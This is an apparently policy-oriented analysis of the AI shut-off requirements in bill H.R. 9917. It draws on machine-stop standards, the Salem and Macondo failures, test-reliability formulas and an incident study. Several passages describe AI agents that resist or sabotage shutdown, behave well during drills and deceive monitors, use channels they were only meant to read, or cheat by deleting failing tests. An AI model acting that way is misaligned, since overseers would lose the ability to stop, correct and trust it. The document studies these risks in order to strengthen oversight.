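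When many agents work together, a shut-off can also act on the channel between them. In July, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software repository that they were only supposed to read, and Perez found no law that covers such a channel. None of these stops can recall a sent email or reverse a completed payment.

### What H.R. 9917 covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A developer that terminates its customers' access can still run the model for its own staff and agents, whereas stopping inference cuts off this internal use as well.

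The bill would require a company to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identified as posing a risk. This power is broader than the bill's title suggests, because the risk could be a breach of the law or of the company's own terms of service as well as a covered incident. Most companies can already suspend an account for breaking their terms, so that part should take little extra work. Suspending a pattern of use that the Secretary has identified could be much harder if the company has no classifier for it.

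The bill directs DHS only to consider requiring that developers be able to throttle a system, or slow it down. This ability is not among the four requirements, although Congressman Ted Lieu said when announcing the bill that developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". DHS would also have to consider requiring the ability to restrict a capability, suspend the system, and move an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, and whether such measures might disrupt critical infrastructure.

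The government could therefore order actions that a company would not have to be ready to take. Broadband Breakfast reports that DHS could order a slowdown. That is a fair reading, because after a covered incident the Secretary could order any proportionate action, and the four required capabilities are only examples. But a company that had never built a way to slow its model might have to choose between disobeying the order and stopping the model completely. CISA could prevent this by requiring in its rules that companies be able to slow their models.

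Throttling would be useful mainly for giving an agent's supervisors more time to read its logs and decide what to do. An agent that takes 600 steps an hour would take only 60 if the developer cut its speed to a tenth. Throttling offers less protection against an agent that can do serious damage in a single step, such as deleting a database.

The bill names no shut-off points outside the developer's service. Perez observes that its measures do not cover the servers on which a deployment runs, the computing hardware or the power supply, and that it does not specify the order in which to apply them. California's SB 1047 would have gone somewhat further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to maintain a shutdown capability in certain circumstances.

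CISA would have some room to interpret the bill broadly. The bill defines an AI system to include software, hardware or a tool that operates autonomously by using AI. The requirement to "shut down such technology" could therefore cover an agent program that the developer runs for customers. A customer's own agent would usually fall outside the duty, because few customers earn $500 million a year by offering others a product built on the model.

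### An agent with work in several places

Suppose a retailer runs an agent on its account with a cloud company, Cloud A. The agent's program sends each step of its task to a model that its developer hosts on other servers. The retailer asked the agent to tidy its customer database and gave it a key to a second cloud company, Cloud B, for heavy calculations. Over a weekend, the agent starts twenty jobs at Cloud B, schedules a script to run every midnight on a software-hosting service, and emails a file to a supplier. On Sunday evening, the retailer's security staff discover that the twenty jobs are copying customers' records to a public web address.

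| Stop | Who can do it | What ends | What continues | In H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the retailer's account with the model | Developer | The agent's use of the model | Agent's program, Cloud B jobs, midnight script | Required |
| Disable the model's ability to write code | Developer | New scripts, for all customers | Agent's other steps, Cloud B jobs, midnight script | DHS must consider |
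| Revoke the key to Cloud B | Retailer or Cloud B | New jobs at Cloud B | Agent's program, the twenty existing jobs, midnight script | Not named |
| Shut down the program's server | Retailer or Cloud A | Agent's program | Cloud B jobs, midnight script | Not named |
| Stop all inference | Developer | Everybody's use of the model | Agent's program, Cloud B jobs, midnight script | Required |
| Cut power to the model's servers | Data-centre operator | The model at that site | Agent's program, Cloud B jobs, midnight script, the model at other sites | Not named |
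| Suspend the retailer's account at Cloud B | Cloud B | The twenty jobs | Agent's program, midnight script | Not named |

The developer cannot end the copying, even by stopping the model for every customer, because the twenty jobs don't need a model to copy records. Cloud B can end the jobs, or the retailer can cancel them through its account there. The retailer must also shut down the agent's program and delete the midnight script, but the supplier will still have the file.

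Software designed to recover from failures may also undo some of these stops. Many programs retry when a request fails, and some switch to another company's model when the usual one is unavailable. Cloud services can replace a failed server automatically, so if the retailer shuts down only the server, Cloud A may start the program again on a new one.

Stopping the model is still worth doing, because the jobs and scripts left behind can only follow the instructions they already have. While the model is running, the agent can look for another route when one is blocked. If some of the jobs at Cloud B also call the model, stopping inference will stall them. The capabilities that H.R. 9917 requires would therefore limit what an agent could do next, but would not end the jobs and scripts it had already started.

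To clean up the rest, the retailer needs a list of everything the agent started. That information is split among the retailer's logs, Cloud B and the software-hosting service. If the Secretary issued a halt order, H.R. 9917 would require the developer to preserve its model weights and telemetry (the data it records about how the system runs). The telemetry might show the model's requests to start jobs, but not necessarily which jobs Cloud B had accepted or whether they were still running.

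Perez found no law that requires companies sharing a deployment to help one another stop it. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical assistance, but only the assistance needed to comply with the act. The response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, relied on voluntary cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

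Perez would require whoever controls each of these places to maintain the capacity to stop an agent. He would also require an interruption plan, written before deployment, that binds every party needed to stop the agent. The first duty would be light for Cloud A and Cloud B, which can already suspend accounts. But a separate plan for every small business that tries an agent would be a heavy burden, so a regulator could limit the requirement to agents that can spend money, start computing jobs or control equipment.

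### Stop categories from machine safety

Engineers have had to define "stop" precisely for factory machinery, where a vague definition can lead to someone losing a hand. The international standard ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, the familiar red buttons. In the passages Perez quotes, an emergency stop is "initiated by a single human action" and overrides the machine's other functions. A second international standard, IEC 60204-1, covers machines' electrical equipment and divides stops into three categories.

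Category 0 is "stopping by immediate removal of power". A bandsaw's motor, for example, loses power and the blade coasts to a halt. In category 1, the machine stops under control and then loses power. A heavy drum may use its motor as a brake, which can stop it sooner than coasting. In category 2, the machine stops under control but keeps its power, as when a robot arm holds a part in mid-air. ISO 13850 allows category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2, because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

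An AI agent depends on inference and credentials to act, much as a machine depends on its power supply. A category 0 stop would end the agent's processes and revoke its keys immediately, but the jobs at Cloud B would keep running, like the coasting blade. In a category 1 stop, software separate from the model would first cancel those jobs, close the agent's connections and save its logs, and then remove its access. This would take longer to finish but might end the harm sooner, as braking does with the drum. A category 2 stop would pause the agent between steps, with its memory intact and its keys valid, so that staff could inspect it and let it continue if the alarm was false.

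CISA could use these categories to give H.R. 9917's terms distinct meanings. Stopping inference could mean the immediate cut, shutting down could mean the controlled stop that ends by removing access, and suspending could mean the pause. If CISA also followed the machinery rule, a company could not count a pause as its emergency shut-off, because a paused agent with valid keys could resume acting.

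The comparison is weaker when it comes to stopping everything with a single human action. A press operator can stop the whole press with one button because one company built it and another owns it outright, but no single action would stop the retailer's agent and all its jobs. ISO 13850 offers a useful concept here, the span of control, which is the part of the machinery that a given button stops. The span normally covers the whole machine, but it can be smaller if stopping everything would create new hazards, and workers must be able to tell which equipment each button covers. A federal standard could likewise require a developer to declare what each of its stops covers. The retailer would then know before an emergency that the developer's switch did not extend to Cloud B.

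### Off-switches inside the chips

All the stops described so far depend on a company's willingness to use them. Some researchers want to build a stop into the chips so that an outside authority could halt them even if the owner refused. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout each AI chip. Each block shuts off a piece of circuitry that the chip needs unless the block receives a valid licence. A new licence has to match random numbers generated by the blocks, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. Somebody trying to disable the off-switch would have to defeat a great many blocks without destroying the chip.

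A chip of this kind would stop unless somebody renewed its permission to run, whereas systems usually run until somebody stops them. The speed of a halt would depend on the length of the licence. If licences lasted a week, chips could continue for up to a week after the authority decided not to renew their licences. Hour-long licences would allow a much faster halt, but an outage at the licensing authority could then stop every chip that depended on it. Perez notes that the value of such a system also depends on who decides on renewal and what evidence they have.

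Petrie says the blocks would take up little space and suit existing chip design methods, but he lists serious obstacles. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the ones already in use. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate. A flaw in the blocks could prevent legitimate use. Requesting a licence would send about ten kilobytes of data out of the chip, which may worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks. Outsiders would have to examine the design, the manufacturing and the handling of cryptographic keys before they could trust the result.

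Ansari describes Petrie's design as the most detailed of its kind and considers enforcement built into hardware still largely theoretical. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reach a similar view in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and graded the technology that governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development. They gave a "low" grade, meaning that not even a working prototype exists, to monitoring or restricting AI through special features in the chips. Doing so at the level of the data centre received a "high" grade, meaning that no technological hurdles remain.

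Barnett and colleagues call their grades preliminary. The high grade covers a mixed group of measures, including "chip kill-switches" and limits on the connections between chips, so it does not show that every one is ready. Their goal is also more ambitious than a federal shut-off standard. They want to be able to stop AI development worldwide, including by developers and governments that do not cooperate, which is much harder than a company stopping its own service.

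They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system in an emergency if it is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down. They suggest further research into possibilities that include turning off parts of the electrical grid, which would harm far more people than the loss of an AI service.

H.R. 9917's 90-day deadline is too short to build off-switches into chips. At the hardware level, cloud companies can currently withhold processors, and data-centre operators can turn them off. Without waiting for new chips, Congress could require these companies to keep those controls working and to act on a halt order.

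### How often the means to stop were missing

Perez's incident study offers some evidence on whether the capacity to stop or the authority to use it is the larger gap. He found no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 cases. He began with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by a non-profit organisation, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified the other 1,400. He then dropped 187 in which AI had been incidental to the harm.

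The study counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study did not count this as a stop because the collision was already over. By that test, 241 incidents had a stop and 972 did not. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts did so in 41. Cloud companies or platforms cut off the system in 34. An automatic cut-off within the system, which is what "kill switch" most literally suggests, worked in only 32.

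For the incidents that had no stop, Perez asked whether one had been possible. He found none in which stopping would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible but something was missing, either the authority to require it or the technical means to carry it out:

| | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
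|---|---|---|
| **By kind of system** | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| **By kind of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Authority was missing in 80 percent of these cases overall, but in only 14 percent of those involving agentic systems. This support for H.R. 9917's duty to build a shut-off is weaker than it first appears, because Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technical means, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents.

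In at least one of Perez's examples, the missing technology was a way to detect a hazard rather than a switch. A Tesla running on Autopilot in 2016 drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the driver. The car had brakes but could not detect the lorry in time, and the capabilities listed in H.R. 9917 would not have enabled it to do so.

The number of cases without authority is large partly because of how Perez classified them. He counted deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as a legal gap because he judged that the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove it. He acknowledges that reliably screening such material before publication is not technically feasible either, so another researcher might count many of these cases as technical.

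The classifications are uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two language models agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. He has no figure for their agreement on whether authority or technology was missing. He re-examined 24 difficult cases in which the models had agreed and changed the classification in five. He fixed the questions in advance, but registered his method for settling disagreements only after the models had finished and he had reviewed a preview of 200 incidents. His registered hypotheses did not include the breakdown by kind of system and harm.

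Agentic systems were stopped in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for other systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. He also considers the classification of autonomy one of the least reliable in the study. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before companies had widely deployed software agents, so the study contains little evidence about the systems that a federal shut-off standard would mainly have to stop.

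## How the shut-off is tested and how reliable it must be

A developer may go for years without having to shut a model down in an emergency. If the shut-off breaks in that time, nobody will notice, because the model keeps running normally. Engineers call this a hidden failure, and the only way to find it before an emergency is to test the shut-off. A law that only requires companies to have a shut-off therefore does not determine how likely it is to work.

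### Failure on demand

Safety engineers express this likelihood as the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety device fails when needed. A smoke alarm with a PFD of 0.01 would fail to sound in about one fire out of a hundred.

The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor that detects the danger to the valve or switch that removes it. To claim a level, a company must also follow prescribed design methods.

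How reliable a shut-off must be depends on how often the danger arises. If a plant needs its emergency stop once in ten years, and its regulator will accept one uncontrolled accident in 10,000 years, the stop may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Such a target is hard to set for AI because there is no agreed estimate of how often a frontier model will need an emergency stop. H.R. 9917 does not set a reliability target.

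The PFD of a single device depends on how often hidden failures occur and how often somebody looks for them. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures per year and T the time between tests in years, and suppose that each test finds any failure and staff repair it at once. At a time t after a test, the chance that the device has already failed is roughly λt, as long as that number is small. It rises steadily from zero to λT and then drops back to zero at the next test, so its average is

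PFD ≈ λT/2.

A device with λ = 0.02 fails about once every fifty years. If its owner tests it once a year, its PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100.

Now suppose the owner installs a second device of the same kind, and either one can perform the stop. The chance that both have failed at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 between tests. That gives 0.0004 / 3, or about 0.00013, which is 1 in 7,500. But this calculation treats the two failures as independent, and some causes disable both devices together. If β is the share of failures that have such a shared cause, the full formula is

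PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With β = 10 percent, the shared-cause term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The total is about 0.00113, or 1 in 880. The shared cause accounts for 88 percent of that total and lowers the pair from SIL 3 to SIL 2. A third identical device would hardly help, because whatever disabled the first two would probably disable it too.

More frequent testing reduces both terms:

| Time between tests | One device | Two devices, no shared cause | Two devices, 10 percent shared cause |
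|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 880 |
| 3 months | 1 in 400 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 1 month | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 12,000 |

An AI developer might have one command that stops inference and another that turns off the servers. If staff have to log in through the same system to use either, a failure of that system disables both. Facebook had a similar failure in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command cut its data centres off from the internet and also disabled the tools its engineers would normally have used to repair the fault. Both controls could also fail because of a bad software update, an expired security certificate, or an agent that has gained administrator privileges over them. A cloud company that can withhold the chips, using its own staff and passwords, gives more independent protection than a second switch inside the developer's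 system.

### Where the formulas do not carry over to software

The formulas describe parts that fail at random as they age, but software does not wear out. A programming error causes a failure whenever the same conditions arise, and a second copy of the program will fail in the same way, so β for two copies is close to 100 percent. The failure rate can also change each time the developer updates the service, so a successful test last month is weak evidence about today's version. For these reasons, IEC 61508 mostly specifies how to design, review and test safety software, and does not require companies to calculate a random failure rate for it.

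The formulas also assume that the emergency does not cause the fault, as when a sprinkler valve fails for reasons unrelated to the fire. An AI agent trying to avoid shutdown might violate this assumption by disabling the switch and creating the emergency at the same time.

A regulator could instead estimate reliability by counting trials. If a shut-off works 299 times in a row, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 successes in a row. Nobody could run that many trials on a reactor, but a developer could automate them on a copy of its service. The result holds only if the trials resemble real emergencies and the system has not changed since the trials. Both conditions are hard to meet for a frontier model.

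### Two breakers with the same fault at Salem

In a reactor like Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, an electric current holds the control rods above the core. The current passes through two circuit breakers, one after the other. If either breaker opens, the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. This emergency stop is called a scram, or trip.

On February 25, 1983, during start-up, the protection system detected low water in a steam generator and sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported the same day, in *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), that operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds after the signal. Each breaker contained two devices that could open it. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, which had stuck. The manual control also operated a shunt coil, which worked.

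The breakers had also failed three days earlier, unnoticed. On February 22 an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so it was unclear which had stopped it. The company recognised the first failure only on February 26, when it re-examined a computer printout, according to an NRC safety evaluation. By then the reactor had run again and the breakers had failed a second time. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, an article from the NRC's office for operating data, calls this the first time an American commercial reactor failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. Power was low on both days and there was no damage.

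The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance of the undervoltage devices. A single breaker had failed in this way twice before at Salem, and others had failed at four more plants, but each time the second breaker had opened and stopped the reactor. In 1974, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication. Workers at Salem applied an unapproved lubricant after a failure in January 1983, and it may have made the mechanism stick, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The same poor maintenance had affected both breakers, so it was a shared cause in the sense of the formula.

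The NRC first had plants with these breakers test the undervoltage device separately from the shunt coil, in most cases within 24 hours. In July 1983 it added longer-term requirements. Plants had to test safety equipment after maintenance, before putting it back into service, and to test the different trip devices independently. At Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants, the automatic signal also had to operate the shunt coil.

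A rule on backup shutdown followed in June 1984 and is still in force as 10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (eCFR). Every pressurised water reactor, the type used at Salem, must have equipment that starts the emergency supply of cooling water and stops the turbine if a scram fails. This equipment must be independent of the trip system and different in design from it, from the sensor's output to the final device. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second scram system. The rule did not require one at Salem, whose reactor was a Westinghouse model. Boiling water reactors, the other common type, need an alternative way to insert the rods and a system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons.

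At a meeting on the NRC's review of Salem, W. Kerr questioned whether new equipment was the right remedy for poor maintenance and poor management. According to the NRC record, he also complained that the review had not established how reliable trip systems were or how reliable the NRC wanted them to be. His first objection is fair, because a company that neglects one system may also neglect a second. But different equipment did help at Salem, where the manual trip worked because the shunt coil was a different device from the one that had stuck.

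In a study of failures to scram, NRC staff estimated that failures with potentially serious consequences would occur about twice in 10,000 years of operating one reactor, and recommended a target of once in a million years. A target like this lets a regulator judge whether a backup is good enough.

The events of February 22 suggest that an AI developer should record which control actually stopped the system. If an engineer orders a model's servers to shut down just as an automatic cut-off should have acted, the model stops and everyone may assume that the cut-off worked.

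### Hidden faults in the Macondo blowout preventer

The blowout preventer at the Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling, sat on the seabed and had backup controls that hid each other's faults. Its last resort was a pair of blades called the blind shear ram, designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. If an explosion severed the connection to the rig, an automatic system called a deadman would close the blades. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could do this alone.

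The most detailed account of the failure is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board concluded that bad wiring in the blue pod had drained a critical battery before the accident, leaving the pod useless. It also found that a valve's two coils in the yellow pod were miswired so that they opposed each other. With both coils powered, the valve would probably have stayed shut, but a second battery had run down, which left one coil to work unopposed.

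The Board therefore believes that the yellow pod did close the blades on April 20, 2010, because one fault had cancelled another. The blades still failed to seal the well. Pressure inside the drill pipe had buckled it, leaving part of it outside the blades, so they punctured the pipe without cutting through it. Oil and gas began to flow again. Transocean, the rig's owner, disagreed about the blue pod and argued that its battery drained only after the deadman had fired.

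Crews had tested the blowout preventer's everyday functions weekly, including a low-pressure way of closing the blades. But the deadman used a separate high-pressure circuit, and neither federal rules nor the industry's recommended practice required anyone to test it. A 2003 study for the federal offshore regulator had warned that with a deadman "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed".

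After the accident the regulator required tests of the deadman, but the Board found these inadequate too. Each of the two pods contained two electronic modules, and any one of the four could complete the sequence. In a test of the whole system, the blades would close even if three modules were dead, and the crew would conclude that everything worked. The manufacturer's factory procedure tested the modules one at a time, and the Board concluded that the faulty wiring could not have passed it.

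The simple formula assumes that a test finds every fault. If a test can detect only a share c of them, the others accumulate until somebody overhauls the device after L years, and the average becomes

PFD ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

If the yearly test of the earlier device (λ = 0.02) misses a fifth of the faults and the owner overhauls the device every ten years, the PFD is 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.028, nearly three times the figure for a perfect test. Weekly testing would remove most of the first term but would not change the second, which comes from the faults the test misses. Similarly, the weekly tests that Macondo's crews ran could not reveal the faults in the deadman.

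The Board also found that the blades were not rated for the thicker pipe the rig had used during most of the drilling. The crew could work around this by cutting the pipe with a stronger set of blades before closing the blind shear ram, but nobody had programmed the deadman to do so. The rig was using thinner pipe by April 20, so the blades' rating did not cause the failure, but the crew could not have relied on the automatic backup for much of the job. An AI shut-off could become inadequate in a similar way if the developer gave its agents new tools after designing the switch.

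### The well control rule since 2016

The federal government paused deepwater drilling after the spill and then revised its safety rules in stages. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore regulator created in 2011, issued a comprehensive rule on blowout preventers in April 2016. The rule called for outside verifiers approved by BSEE and required companies to report equipment failures. It also gave companies until 2023 to install a mechanism that positions the pipe between the blades.

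The first Trump administration loosened the rule in May 2019. By then BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from it, according to the *Regulatory Tracker*, a database kept by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP). The change let companies choose their own independent verifiers without BSEE's approval. It also let BSEE allow pressure tests of blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14, if the company monitored the equipment's condition. By the simple formula, the longer interval would raise the PFD by half, unless the monitoring found faults sooner.

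The Biden administration tightened the rule again in August 2023. Companies had to begin analysing a failure within 90 days instead of 120 and report failures directly to BSEE. Until then, they could report them to a federal statistics office, which published only combined figures. If BSEE could not send someone to witness a test, the company had to submit the results within 72 hours.

In February 2026 BSEE proposed changing the rule again. The proposal would alter the deadline for starting a failure analysis, how companies submit failure data, and the records they keep of their verifiers' qualifications. BSEE (2026) says the changes would not affect how the equipment must operate or make drilling less safe. The comment period closed on March 25, and the 2023 requirements remain in force unless a final rule replaces them.

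In July the Interior Department merged the two offshore bureaus it had split after the spill to keep safety enforcement separate from the leasing of drilling rights. Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger reversed a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August the department proposed loosening the rules for exploratory drilling in Alaska's Arctic waters (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

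Over ten years, testing and verification requirements have moved back and forth with the party in power. If Congress wants regular tests of AI shut-offs to survive a change of administration, it would be safer to put the duty to test in the statute and leave only the technical details to CISA.

### Drills for an AI service

A blowout preventer is hard to test fully because cutting real pipe can damage its blades. An AI developer can stop and restart a model without harming it, so the main drawback of a live drill is that it interrupts service to customers.

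A developer can avoid interrupting its live service by rehearsing the shut-off on a copy. The copy should include an agent with jobs running on other companies' servers, because a drill that ends when the model stops responding would miss any jobs still running there. Rehearsals are cheap enough to run every day, but the copy may differ from the live service in ways that affect the shut-off, such as which employees have which passwords.

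Live drills can find those differences. A developer could stop the model in one data centre, or for one percent of accounts, much as chemical plants move an emergency valve part of the way to check that it has not stuck. Netflix has for years used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers find weaknesses while they are there to fix them. But a partial drill cannot show whether the developer could stop everything at once. The best time to test a full shutdown is just before a model's release, when no customers are using it yet.

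Testing at fixed intervals suits equipment that ages slowly, but AI services change constantly. A rule could therefore require a rehearsal after every significant update, as well as partial live drills every three months. The NRC similarly requires tests after maintenance. Developers should also test each shut-off with the others disabled, since a working shut-off can hide the failure of another.

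The shut-off also depends on people, and the Chemical Safety Board noted that even SIL 1 or 2 is hard to reach once a calculation includes the human response. Norway's guideline for blowout preventers sets a minimum of SIL 2 for sealing a well around a pipe, or with no pipe in it, but the requirement covers only what happens after the operator pushes the button. An AI drill that started at that point would not test how quickly staff recognize the problem. In July, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own agents were responsible. Some drills should therefore come without warning, perhaps at night, and start with the kind of evidence staff would see in a real emergency.

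A shut-off test is also easier to pass when the model cooperates. An agent as deceptive as OpenAI's were in July might behave well during a test and resist later. Developers could include agents instructed to evade the shut-off, and measure the result with equipment the agents cannot reach. A more capable model might still find another way around it. Perez argues that lawmakers should treat failure in such complex systems as normal and require safeguards for when the shut-off fails.

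### Who watches and what the public learns

Letting companies certify their own drills is cheapest, but a company under commercial pressure may choose easy tests. An outside auditor is more independent, though the company usually pays for the audit. Britain, Norway and Australia all require independent verification of critical offshore equipment. The Chemical Safety Board supported this practice but warned that without an active regulator it could become a formality in which "a company pays another company to tell them they are operating safely".

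An outside inspection also covers only what the inspector is told to check. In the weeks before the Macondo accident, Transocean hired a firm to assess the rig. The firm's recommendations included painting, dealing with corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying some of the blowout preventer's seals. Its task did not include checking whether the emergency system would work. An AI auditor would need a list of shut-offs to test, with a time limit for each.

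Federal inspectors would be the most independent witnesses, but CISA may not have enough of them. As a workable compromise based on the 2023 well control rule, CISA could have the right to attend any drill, choose a few without notice, and receive prompt results from the rest.

A company could publish the date of each drill, what it covered, how long the stop took and whether it succeeded, and give the technical details only to CISA. Publishing every detail of a failed drill could show an attacker, or a future model, where the shut-off was weak, but if companies published nothing, customers and legislators could not tell a tested shut-off from an untested one. CISA could use the details to warn other developers about faults they might share. The separate breaker failures before Salem, for example, were more alarming together than each had seemed at its own plant.

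### What the current proposals require

H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires a covered company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop its system, but requires no test, drill or demonstration before an emergency. The only mandatory check comes after the Secretary of Homeland Security has issued a halt order and the company has confirmed that it complied, so a hidden failure could cause harm before the check finds it.

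CISA might be able to fill this gap. It could write drills into its rules, arguing that a company cannot maintain a capability without testing it, though a company could reply that Congress would have mentioned drills if it had wanted to require them. CISA could also recommend drills in its voluntary standards, or ask for evidence that a shut-off works, using its power to investigate and demand documents. Whether it took any of these steps would depend on its priorities.

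A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly protects a company that tests its shut-off and finds a fault. But if a company never tests, its 30 days do not begin until an emergency exposes the fault. Congress could limit the protection to companies that have carried out the required drills.

Because the bill does not count events during structured testing as covered incidents, a developer would not have to report a model that sabotaged its own shutdown in a drill. Requiring companies to report every failed test might discourage them from running hard ones, but a model's resistance to shutdown in a drill is the clearest advance warning a regulator could get. Confidential, penalty-free reports would meet both concerns. The bill would already shield such reports from open-records requests, but it does not provide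 for publishing even a summary.

Illinois's SB 315 would bring in outside auditors without waiting for a halt order, which is an advantage over H.R. 9917. However, the state AI laws that Perez examined are not about stopping systems, so an auditor in Illinois may have no legal shut-off standard to apply. The auditor could then check only what the developer promised in its own safety documents.

The outside auditor in the White House accord would have the same difficulty, and a company could pass its audit without ever trying to stop a model. The accord and SB 315 provide for auditors but don't require a shut-off, and H.R. 9917, which does require one, provides for no auditor before an emergency. The simplest fix would be to amend H.R. 9917 to make covered companies test each required shut-off before release and at set intervals afterwards, with an independent witness and a report to CISA.

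## What evidence should trigger a halt

Even a well-tested shut-off prevents harm only if somebody uses it in time. A trigger is the event or evidence that permits or requires a halt. If a law sets the trigger too high, a dangerous system keeps running while officials wait for proof, but if it sets the trigger too low, false alarms cut hospitals and businesses off from a service they depend on.

A trigger can work automatically or leave the decision to a person. An automatic trigger is fast but responds only to what its designers chose to measure. A person can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but needs time and may hesitate. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorses kill switches under human control, while Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers a switch "not enough" and wants continuous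 automated monitoring. The two ideas are compatible, because a monitor can raise the alarm and a person can then decide how to respond.

A trigger can also require actual harm or include threatened harm. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed a hub that would collect reports of both. It would use the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's terms, "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for threatened harm. Actual harm is firmer evidence, but if the first harm is a catastrophe, a halt after it is too late. Finally, a law can allow a halt based on one signal or require several. Requiring several prevents some false alarms but misses more real emergencies.

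Senator Kennedy's bill leaves all these choices to the company that owns the model. H.R. 9917 settles some of them in its definition of a "covered incident".

### What counts as a covered incident

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt after any of four listed kinds of event has occurred.

One is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The bill does not specify who must interfere, so an employee who blocked a shutdown might count as well as a model that did. This event is fairly easy to prove because the instruction and its failure should both leave records. But it can happen only after someone has tried to stop the system.

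Another trigger is conduct by an AI system that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It is the only one of the four triggers that requires harm. Officials can count deaths quickly, but proving that an AI system caused them could take months, as it often does to find the cause of a plane crash. Estimates of economic damage would depend on whether they included customers' lost business.

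The third trigger is the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Investigators can prove that it hid an action by comparing one set of logs with another. They would have to infer a hidden intention from the system's behaviour and any reasoning it wrote down.

The last is a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining access to its own weights. Because these are examples, much milder misbehaviour could qualify. A coding agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the program fixed is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Perez cites a July report in which Britain's AI Security Institute said that every frontier model it tested had attempted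 to cheat. If models behave similarly for paying customers, covered incidents may happen every day, and the main limit on the Secretary would be the requirement that an order be proportionate.

The definition therefore covers many kinds of misbehaviour, but only misbehaviour that has already happened. If researchers found that criminals could easily use a model to disable hospitals' computers, but nobody had yet done so, the Secretary could not order a halt, because no incident "has occurred". The bill's provisions on suspending accounts and on graduated measures do cover the risk of an incident, but neither expressly lets the Secretary order a halt before one happens.

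In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu describes a broader power, saying it must be possible to turn off a system that "goes rogue" or has "capabilities you did not expect". Under his bill, the company could turn off such a system, but the Secretary could order the company to do so only if the system had concealed the capability or another covered incident had occurred.

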